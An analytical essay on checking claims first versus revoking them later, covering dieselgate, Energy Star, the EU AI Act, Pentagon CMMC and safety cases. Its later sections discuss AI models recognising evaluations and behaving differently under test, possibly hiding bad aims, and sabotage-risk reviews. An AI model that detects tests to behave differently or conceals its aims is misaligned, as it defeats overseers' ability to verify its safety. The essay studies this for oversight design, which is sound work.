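Volkswagen cheated such a test with software that recognised when a diesel car was in a laboratory emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. On the road, the cars emitted far more. The manipulation came to light in September 2015 (Jereb, 2019, *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal*) and affected about 8.5 million cars in the EU. The United States also requires approval before sale for emissions, though not for safety, and Volkswagen deceived the American regulator in the same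 way, so the case doesn't show that the American system is better. In the formula's terms, s, the share of false claims that checking catches, was close to zero for this lie, however much the regulators spent on laboratory tests.

European authorities had put few resources into checking carmakers' claims. *See, hear, speak no evil* (Transport & Environment, 2016) collects the answers they gave to a European Parliament inquiry. Luxembourg's authority had no test facilities. It mainly checked paper reports of tests that carmakers had run on their own premises, and it could get through one about every 17 minutes. An American patent examiner has about 18 hours per application. The German and Dutch authorities admitted that they ran no checks of their own beyond the approval test. EU law had banned the kind of software Volkswagen used since 2007, but according to the report, no regulator had enforced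 the ban. Transport & Environment campaigns for stricter rules, but most of this evidence comes from the regulators' own answers.

The approval replaced later checks when it should have been the first of several. Once an authority had issued its certificate, nobody was responsible for checking whether cars on the road behaved like the one tested in the laboratory. The carmaker could also choose which country's authority to apply to, which gave the authorities a reason to be lenient, as any certifier has when it depends on its applicants for business.

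The EU responded by adding the American method to its own. National authorities must now run regular spot checks on vehicles they have already approved and publish the results, according to VDA, the German carmakers' association. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also gained powers to test vehicles itself, suspend or withdraw approvals and impose penalties, according to the European Court of Auditors. *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain* reports the auditors' warning that makers may find ways around the new tests too, and that the high cost of testing may limit how much of it independent groups can do.

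### The alarm clock that ran on petrol

Getting past the Energy Star programme took much less skill than Volkswagen's engineers needed to get past a laboratory test. Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than their rivals, and in 2009 more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers carried it. The label was valuable to manufacturers because federal agencies generally had to buy labelled products or others that the government had designated as efficient, and states were about to spend nearly $300 million on rebates for people who bought labelled appliances.

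Between June 2009 and March 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, set up four fake companies, each with little more than a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone. All four became official Energy Star partners within two weeks. They then submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010).

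One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system approved it because the energy figures were plausible, and officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description. Another was a room air cleaner whose picture showed an electric heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It queried a dehumidifier that claimed to be 20% more efficient than the best on its list, but accepted an email from the fake company saying the figure was right.

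The results differ sharply according to whether the rules for that kind of product called for confirmation from an outside body:

| Did the rules require outside confirmation? | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Yes (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Officials rejected a ventilating fan after the testing institute named in the application told them it had never seen the fan. They rejected a light bulb because no designated laboratory had certified it. The air cleaner got through because officials asked only the applicant, not the outside laboratory, whether it met the laboratory's safety standard. Four products in that row are too few to prove much by themselves, but the reason for each decision is clear. An outside check protected the label only when officials confirmed it with someone other than the applicant.

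GAO measured how easily a liar could get a certificate, not how many real companies lied, so its results are evidence about s but not about p, the share of claims that are false. Energy Star caught two of the 17 false applications it decided, or 12%. GAO's test also left out what might happen after certification, and Energy Star's officials argued that their protection came from this later stage. Competitors tested each other's products, the programme tested some popular models itself, and lying on the form was a crime.

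Competitors did sometimes challenge a company's claims. After complaints from rivals, the Department of Energy reached an agreement with LG in November 2008 about how to test some of its refrigerators, and later ordered the company to remove the label from some of them by 20 January 2010. LG fought the department in court. Rivals can't buy and test a product that doesn't exist, but a real fraudster would more likely sell an ordinary refrigerator with false figures, which they could test. The other safeguards were weaker. Earlier audits had found no robust programme for testing labelled products on sale, and the forms' warning about criminal penalties cited the wrong part of the US legal code.

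The agencies had already planned in December 2009 to have independent laboratories test most kinds of product before Energy Star certified them. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* reported that the programme was overhauling its certification and enforcement after a report that Wendt called embarrassing. It is hard to establish how far this improved compliance. A comparison would require the share of labelled products that missed the standard under self-certification, which GAO's test with fake products did not measure. The new rules would probably have stopped most of GAO's applications, since laboratories cannot test products that do not exist. They would do less about a maker who sends the laboratory an unusually good sample, so the programme would still need to buy products from shops and test them.

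### How the EU AI Act divides the work

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, an AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, that is already covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. It can also count as high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of these uses.

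For most Annex III uses, the company that provides the system assesses it under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which requires no prior review by anyone outside the company. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system in use match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in an EU database.

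The Annex VII procedure uses a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The body audits the quality management system and examines the documentation and the data used to train and test the AI system. It can ask for more tests or run its own. If other means fail, it can also examine the trained model. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, which it can later suspend or withdraw.

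Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions, can require assessment by a notified body. Even their providers can choose internal control if they have fully applied official EU standards. For AI inside a regulated product, the provider follows the assessment procedure for that product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, confirms that adding AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. If product law lets a manufacturer assess itself by applying official standards, the manufacturer may continue to do so, provided it also applies standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

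A provider can avoid even internal control by declaring under Article 6(3) that its system is not high-risk, although its use is on the Annex III list. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type, or prepares material for a decision that a person will make. A system that profiles individual people never qualifies. The provider must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, show it to the authorities on request and register the system. An authority that disagrees can impose the full rules, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape them.

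The omnibus kept the registration but shortened the form. Providers still name the legal condition they rely on, and the authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but providers no longer have to enter a short summary of why the system is not high-risk. Dropping those few lines saves them very little work, but it means that a researcher or a rejected job applicant who looks up the system will find the conclusion without the reasons, and will have less to challenge.

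### What applies in December 2026

Providers do not yet have to carry out these assessments or certify that their systems conform, because the omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including the rule that classifies them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's original bans, for example on some manipulative systems |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
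| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

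AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, lists the same dates for the new bans, the marking of content and the Annex III rules.

The delay may last longer than the table suggests for many systems. A high-risk system on the market before its compliance date does not have to comply until its provider significantly changes the design. One lawful sale also exempts later copies of the same type and model. A company could therefore sell a recruitment system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without ever assessing it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged. The exemption matters less for AI than it would for cars, because few AI products stay unchanged for long, but it gives providers a reason to call their changes minor.

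Once the rules apply, national market surveillance authorities will have to find false declarations. If an authority finds that a system is risky and breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the system out of use among customers who already have it. If the provider does nothing, the authority can act itself.

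The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those within very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and order a company to give access to its system, explain it and keep records. If the company resists, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover per day. A national authority that suspects one of these systems must ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The 15-day limit therefore covers only the last part of the revocation lag.

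The Act's fines can also give companies a reason to lie. Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can cost a large company up to 3% of worldwide turnover, while giving the authorities misleading answers can cost up to 1%. Suppose a company knows it has broken the rules, an honest answer would certainly bring the 3% fine, and a detected lie would bring both fines in full. Lying then lowers the expected fine unless the chance of detection is at least 75%. Authorities can impose less than the maximum, and they can count dishonesty against a company when they set the amount. Still, a regime that depends on companies' own statements would work better if it punished lies at least as heavily as the violations they hide.

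### Which of a car's advantages an AI system has

Self-certification works fairly well for cars because they must meet a measurable standard, inspectors can buy and test them, each car has its own identification number, and manufacturers can usually afford to correct problems. AI systems have these advantages to very different degrees.

The AI Act most clearly lacks a measurable standard. US law requires car safety standards to be stated in objective terms, so a laboratory can test whether a car meets them. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which no laboratory can test until someone decides what level is appropriate for, say, a system that ranks job applicants. Technical standards are supposed to settle this, and the European Union sensibly gave their delay as one of its main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. When a provider certifies itself against a vague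 requirement, it is offering an opinion, which a challenger can hardly prove false. Narrower claims, such as an error rate on a named set of test cases, are much closer to a measurement like a car's braking distance, and an oversight body could reasonably accept such claims before verifying them.

Some AI systems are easy for outsiders to test, while others are nearly impossible. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot and try it, but a bank's credit-scoring system is not on sale to researchers, so only an authority with legal powers can examine it. Even a public system is harder to test reliably than a car, because the provider can change it overnight and the version an inspector tested may be gone a month later. Cheating by detecting the test, as Volkswagen did, is also easier in a product that consists entirely of software. A provider could write code that recognises a regulator's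 account or a well-known test, and a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Inspectors should therefore test under ordinary customer accounts, use questions the provider has not seen, and compare the results with records of real use.

Cars are losing some of this advantage. NHTSA confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2020) that makers may certify vehicles that the agency's own procedures cannot test. This leaves room for new designs, but NHTSA must find another way to check makers' claims about those vehicles.

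An AI system that runs on the provider's own computers is easier to trace than any car. The provider knows which accounts use it and can switch it off for all of them at once, so c in the recall formula is close to 100%. If people have downloaded the model and run it on their own machines, c may be close to zero, because nobody has a list of the copies. An oversight body could accept a safety claim for a hosted system but check the same claim before a provider releases a model for download.

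Large developers can pay for much ordinary harm, but not for a catastrophe. Many high-risk systems will come from much smaller firms, such as a start-up that sells exam-marking software to schools. The Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, which protects them from ruin but also weakens the deterrent. The extreme case is a company like the four that GAO invented, which had no assets to seize and no real address. NHTSA requires foreign makers to appoint a US resident, which at least gives the authorities someone to serve legal papers on, and the AI Act similarly requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU. Neither rule ensures that the company can pay. An oversight body that accepts a small provider's own certificate could also ask for proof of insurance.

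## Security attestations by suppliers to the US government

A government can refuse to buy from a small firm unless the firm makes a security claim in the contract. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has relied on this for years. About 200,000 companies supply it, and many keep sensitive but unclassified military information on their own computers. The department long accepted their word that they were protecting this information. It then planned to have outside assessors check tens of thousands of them, but suspended the plan in July 2026, four months before the checks were to become a condition of new contracts.

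The White House budget office asked software makers for a signed statement about their security practices, then dropped the requirement without moving to outside checks.

### What the Pentagon found when it looked

The standard for defence contractors is NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They cover, for example, who can log in and how a company finds and fixes weaknesses in its network. The department has required contractors that handle the protected information to meet them since 2016, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

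The DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, tested that promise in its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out because their contracts had expired or they held no controlled unclassified information on their own systems. The auditors found deficiencies at the other nine, including weak passwords and known but unfixed vulnerabilities. These results can't be used to estimate a compliance rate because the nine firms were not a statistical sample. The finding about the department itself is more solid. Its contracting offices had no process for checking security before awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved protected information.

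In September 2020 the Department of Defense told contracting officers to verify that contractors had implemented the requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* points out that the rule covered only new contracts and extensions. Much of the verification consisted of contractors grading themselves, and the department's scoring guide, *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), assigned "Low" confidence to any score a contractor had generated itself.

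Government assessors have since examined a larger group, and only 25% of about 300 assessments over several years found a company that met all 110 requirements, an official told Federal News Network. The same official gave an earlier count in README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*, saying that three-quarters of 220 contractors fell short and had to sign an agreement to fix the problems. The two counts probably overlap, so the earlier one adds little independent support.

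Using 75% as p, the share of false claims in the earlier formula, would be a mistake. Neither account explains how the assessors chose the companies, and a contractor that honestly gave itself a low score did not lie. The test is also very strict, because a company must meet all 110 requirements to pass. A company with a 98.75% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would miss fewer than two on average but have only a 25% chance of passing. In reality failures surely cluster, so some companies must have missed many more than two.

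Contractors also seem overconfident. In a survey by the software vendor Kiteworks, 96% were confident that their self-reported score would survive scrutiny, while 29% had the evidence Kiteworks looked for (*273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*). The 29% figure is somewhat suspect, because part of the evidence was the use of a government-authorised platform, and Kiteworks sells a platform for exchanging sensitive data. But the 96% figure is hard to reconcile with the government's assessments, unless the companies assessed were unusually weak.

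### The three levels of CMMC

The Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, in 2020 and simplified it in 2024. CMMC mainly requires contractors to show that they perform duties they already had. The official running a purchase decides how sensitive the information is, and the invitation to bid then specifies the CMMC level that the winner must hold when the department awards the contract.

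| Level and information | Requirements | Who assesses | Planned start | Status since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: routine contract information | 15 | the company, every year | 10 November 2025 | in force |
| 2: protected information that is not defence-related | 110 | the company, every three years | 10 November 2025 | in force |
| 2: defence-related protected information | 110 | an outside assessor, every three years | 10 November 2026 | suspended |
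| 3: protected information tied to critical programmes | 134 | the department, every three years | 10 November 2027 | suspended |

The department planned to finish the rollout on 10 November 2028. Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply, so even companies that have passed an outside assessment vouch for their own compliance in the years between assessments.

The department expected only 2% of its suppliers to qualify for self-assessment at Level 2 and 35% to need an outside assessment, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number needing outside assessment at roughly 80,000. A subcontractor needs certification only if it handles the information itself, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains.

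### Eighty thousand companies and 633 assessors

In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. If 80,000 companies each need an assessment every three years, the assessors must complete about 26,700 a year. That is 42 for each assessor, or nearly one a week, even if each assessment needs only one assessor. Experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the programme needed thousands of assessors.

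*The November 2026 CMMC Deadline and What to Expect*, by the compliance vendor Continuum GRC, put the queue at six months. The vendor had an interest in making companies hurry, but the arithmetic makes a long queue believable. A company that fails goes to the back of the queue and can't compete for contracts that require certification. The formula in the first section left out this cost of waiting, which honest companies also bear.

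GAO had already reported in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they could waive the requirement, and GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

Hiring assessors faster would have risked letting in unqualified ones. A 2025 inspector general's audit, described by the lawyer Shaw, concluded that the department had not effectively carried out its own procedures for vetting assessment firms before authorising them. An unqualified assessor lowers s, the share of false claims that a check catches, while the company still pays full price for the assessment.

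The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The top figure is about $39,000 a year over three years. That is negligible for a large contractor, but a machine shop that earns $200,000 a year from defence work would spend about a fifth of that income on it. About three-quarters of the department's suppliers are small businesses.

### Why the department stopped

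On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification due in November and all later phases. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cited "prohibitive compliance costs" driving innovative companies away. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, also admitted there were too few assessors to meet the deadline (*War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). Contracting officers had to remove the outside-assessment requirements from new solicitations. They must also remove them from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next routine modification (Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, 2026).

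The shortage of assessors is a good reason for delay. The argument about cost is weaker because it mixes the price of being checked with the price of meeting the standard. The department had for years required contractors handling protected information to meet all 110 requirements. If a company leaves because it can't afford to meet them, the department had been paying less partly because that company was not doing what it had promised. Level 3 is different because it adds 24 requirements. According to Greenberg Traurig's guide to that level, the department's estimates for small businesses are $2.7 million at the start and $490,000 a year afterwards.

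Davies also objects that "compliance doesn't equal security," as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. An assessment describes one moment, while attackers keep changing their methods. The same is true of the self-assessments that the department kept, so the objection supports more frequent checks or continuous monitoring but doesn't support relying on unchecked statements.

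The department asked companies for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half favoured the pause, though these companies would have had to pay for the assessments. The assessment firms, which also had money at stake, asked how anyone would now prove that contractors were following the rules. Davies conceded that the department still had to resolve this. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

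For now the department relies on self-assessments and "select" assessments by its own staff. Every contract that required the information to be protected still requires it.

### The software makers' form

The White House budget office told agencies in 2022 to use software only from makers that attested to secure development practices. A company officer signed a standard government form declaring, for example, that the company built its software in a protected environment and checked it for known vulnerabilities. A maker that could not attest to every practice could offer a plan for closing the gaps.

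The budget office has since rescinded the requirement, saying it had put paperwork ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on the risk. It may still ask for the form, and may also ask for a list of a product's components.

An agency that asks detailed questions about the few products it depends on most could get better information than the form provided, but one short of staff may ask for nothing. Suppliers could also face different demands from each agency, which the common form had avoided.

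The two programmes make a poor experiment on verification because their suppliers attest to different things. A defence contractor describes the present state of its own network, which an assessor can inspect, while a software maker describes how its staff work, and its product may run in dozens of agencies. The software programme also produced no compliance rate to compare with the Pentagon's 25%, and the Pentagon suspended outside assessment before it became a general condition of contracts.

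The closest evidence of a result is an industry survey reported by MeriTalk, in which 63% of companies that went to an outside assessor early said they had passed at the first attempt. Some of the difference from 25% may be the effect of verification, since a company that knows an assessor is coming has a reason to fix security problems beforehand. But these companies chose to go early, 97% used outside help to prepare, and they reported their own results. Private assessors may also be more lenient than the government's. None of these figures measures whether certified companies lose less data to hackers, which is what the programme is meant to achieve.

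### The False Claims Act

A contractor that lies about its security can lose the contract and also be liable under the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly uses a false statement to get money from the federal government owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company that signs an attestation without checking it can still be liable. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

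The defence contractor MORSECORP settled such a case with the Justice Department in March 2025 for $4.6 million. In January 2021 it had reported a score of 104 on the NIST requirements, where scores range from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142. The company corrected the score in June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. The insider who brought the case received $851,000.

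The false score stood for 29 months, and for the last 11 the company had a figure from its own consultant. No routine Pentagon check exposed it. Accepting claims first and revoking them later requires someone to challenge false ones. The reward led an employee to do this, and the employee could see records that outsiders cannot.

The suspension of CMMC does not weaken this threat, because the Act still covers every attestation that contractors have already made, as Kiteworks notes. But the threat may still be too weak to deter lying. If a liar gains as much as the government loses, and the separate penalty for each claim is ignored, triple damages deter the lie only when the chance of detection is above one in three. Government assessors examined 220 contractors in three years, under 0.3% of the 80,000 that handle defence-related information. Nearly all the remaining detection would have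 to come from insiders, and in a ten-person machine shop the only insider who understands the network may be the owner. The government's loss is also hard to measure when a contractor with poor security delivers parts that work perfectly.

The 633 assessors could handle random audits much more easily than universal certification. If they audited a third of the 80,000 companies in each three-year cycle, each assessor would complete about 14 assessments a year instead of 42. The department could still insist on checking first at Level 3, because cancelling a contract does not retrieve a weapon design that a foreign government has copied.

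The Act would also apply to some AI developers. A developer that knowingly gives a federal agency false test results to win a contract risks triple damages, and any engineer who knows the real results has a reason to come forward. If the developer publishes the same false results on its website and sells only to private customers, the Act does not apply, because no federal money is involved.

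## Safety cases: an argument accepted before operation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A checklist, such as the 110 requirements that the Pentagon's assessors use to check a contractor's network, works when people broadly know what makes a system safe. Where they don't, some industries require the operator to make a safety case for its own plant or aircraft.

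*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers should adopt safety cases, dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Engineers should begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they dismantle the system. A safety case gives an oversight body more to check than a bare attestation does, because the body can test each step of the reasoning separately.

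### Piper Alpha and the rule that followed

On 6 July 1988, fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018).

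The government introduced the rule in 1992. After November 1995 it was an offence to operate an installation without a case approved by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, according to Hudson, in *NEW SAFETY RULES CHALLENGE U.K. OPERATORS, REGULATORS*. HSE's staff examine whether the case shows that the operator:

- has a management system good enough to comply with safety law
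- has arrangements for auditing that system
- has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
- has evaluated those risks and taken measures to control them

Acceptance means the regulator is satisfied on these points. It does not certify that the platform is safe, and the operator stays responsible if something goes wrong. The operator must then run the platform as the case describes and get a new acceptance before making major changes, though it can make smaller ones without one.

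The operator must also arrange for an independent person to check the equipment that prevents major accidents. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* explains that this person has no duties under the regulations. The operator must ensure that the checks are effective, and HSE inspects whether it does. Before the Volkswagen scandal, European car regulators had no comparable routine for checking cars after approval.

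Operators submitted 215 safety cases for existing installations and designs, all but one on time, as Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY* reported. Existing platforms could keep operating while HSE read their cases, so even this strict form of verify-before-grant began with a period in which platforms operated without accepted safety cases.

A specialist staff can read 215 cases properly, but the Pentagon's 633 assessors could hardly have done the same for 80,000 companies. The most capable AI models come from a handful of developers, so a shortage of reviewers is a weaker reason to skip review there. The pace of releases is a bigger problem. An offshore platform may stand for decades, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released three successive versions of its Mythos model between June and November 2026. A regulator that took two years over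 each case would be judging models that customers had already stopped using. It would need a rule, like the one for offshore platforms, about which changes are large enough to require a new acceptance.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ in an independent role, according to *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry into the loss (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books.

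Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. But the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. People who already believe an aircraft is safe will tend to treat an unresolved hazard as a formality rather than a reason to ground it.

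Thirty years without a particular kind of accident is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the yearly risk is constant, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 10% a year.

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the wider problem "paper safety". He complained of safety cases that were too long, used obscure language, were routinely written by outside contractors, and drew too little on the people who operated the equipment. Some audits checked only whether the process had been followed. His inquiry had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", a modest remedy, but one that directs the writer to look for what could go wrong.

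The Nimrod example weakens any argument that a safety case or an independent adviser is enough by itself. An oversight body should ask whether anyone involved in the safety case had a reason to find faults in it.

### A worked example: arguing that a model cannot do something

Researchers began adapting safety cases to advanced AI in earnest in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues divided the possible arguments into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, other measures would prevent one, the model would not cause one even if it could, or a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for the model. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues expected the first real cases to rely on inability arguments, because the methods for making them were relatively well established. They expected these arguments to stop working as models improved.

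The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that is now the AI Security Institute, worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI on a template argument about hacking. Their *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) breaks the main claim into smaller claims and connects each one to evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

In this invented example, a developer claims that its model gives an amateur no significant help in attacking an electricity company's network. The first four claims below follow the template's steps, and the fifth covers what happens after the tests.

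| Claim | Evidence and argument | A reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has considered every serious way the model could help. | Security experts listed possible attacks, using records of past ones. | Attackers may find a route that nobody listed. |
| 2. The test tasks are easier than the real attacks. | Each attack includes steps like those in the tests, so a model that fails the tests could not carry it out. | An amateur may need help with only one step, which the model can do. |
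| 3. The tests drew out the model's full ability. | Testers gave it hacking tools and many attempts, and switched off its refusals. | Better prompts or tools might have raised the score. The model may have recognised the test and held back. |
| 4. The model failed the tasks. | The developer supplies scores and full transcripts. | There were few tasks, and some failures were near misses. |
| 5. The results still hold after release. | The developer keeps the model on its own computers and retests each update. | A customer may fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, or connect it to better tools. A thief may copy it. |

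A developer can answer some of these objections with more work, such as testing a fine-tuned copy or paying outside testers to get the highest score they can. The first objection is harder to answer because no experiment can show that a list is complete.

Tests can also become too easy to support an inability argument, which depends on the model failing at something. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR (2026) concluded that these tasks could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and by then it was running short of ready-made tasks that were hard enough. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement relied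 partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

The concern that models recognise tests is also real, though the size of the problem is unclear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits of how Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves. In 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. The audits covered conduct, not hacking skill. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so a reader can't tell how much to discount the good results.

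The prediction by Buhl and colleagues came true for hacking in less than two years. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. Anthropic's safety argument for hacking now relies on blocking dangerous requests in Fable and giving only vetted users direct access to Mythos. Anthropic still makes an inability claim about chemical and biological weapons, saying the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

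### How doubts add up

The argument about the electricity company works only if all five claims are true. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each, and the claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true gives no information about the others. The chance that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A reviewer who finds every step convincing should therefore still assume a 23% chance that the argument contains a flaw. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the reviewer would need to be about 99% sure of each claim. With 20 claims at 95% each, the chance that all are true falls to 36%.

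The assumption of independence has a limited effect here. The chance that all five claims are true is 75% if at most one can be false, and 95% if they can only be false together. Assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range.

A flaw in the argument also does not mean that the model is dangerous, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But if the model were dangerous in one in ten cases where the argument was flawed, about 2.3% of such safety claims would be false. That is above the 0.6% at which checking first became worth the money in the first section's example with a possible billion-dollar loss.

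Independence matters much more when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive bad aims that nobody has detected, based on four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the particular training these models received, and tests of the models themselves. This conclusion is stronger than what the report claims for any of the four grounds alone.

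That can be legitimate. If four independent grounds each halve the odds of hidden bad aims, together they divide the odds by 16. But a model that was good at hiding its aims might pass the present tests, and an earlier model with the same skill might have left a clean record too. The two grounds would then be little stronger than one ground alone. The first ground also resembles the belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had always flown, though the models' record is much shorter. Anthropic does offer other evidence, and it lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

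### Developers' risk reports and their outside reviews

Anthropic's first report of this kind, in 2025, assessed the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version would leave out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated 28 October, after customers had been using both models for months.

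Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 11 February 2026, and METR's review on 12 March. METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places. It mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment (s in the earlier formula), meaning how likely the tests were to detect bad aims if the model had them. A clean result from an insensitive test is only weak evidence that the model has no bad aims. Anthropic had meanwhile sent a revised text, and METR said in its March 2026 announcement that it expected the public report to change accordingly. Outside review can evidently improve a report even when the reviewer cannot reject it.

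Anthropic also published a broader report in February, part of which argued that there was little catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. In its May 2026 review, METR objected to the use of staff surveys, because its own research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar ones. METR also pointed out that AI could add to the risk by greatly accelerating research before it could do all the work alone. The review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had already given to selected organisations.

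METR reviewed two parts of the August report separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. Still, when a developer can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favorable on average than the full set written.

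For the part on automated research, METR had far more access, including to extensive non-public company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research. This disagreement matters despite the shared conclusion, because a developer that recognises the threshold late loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

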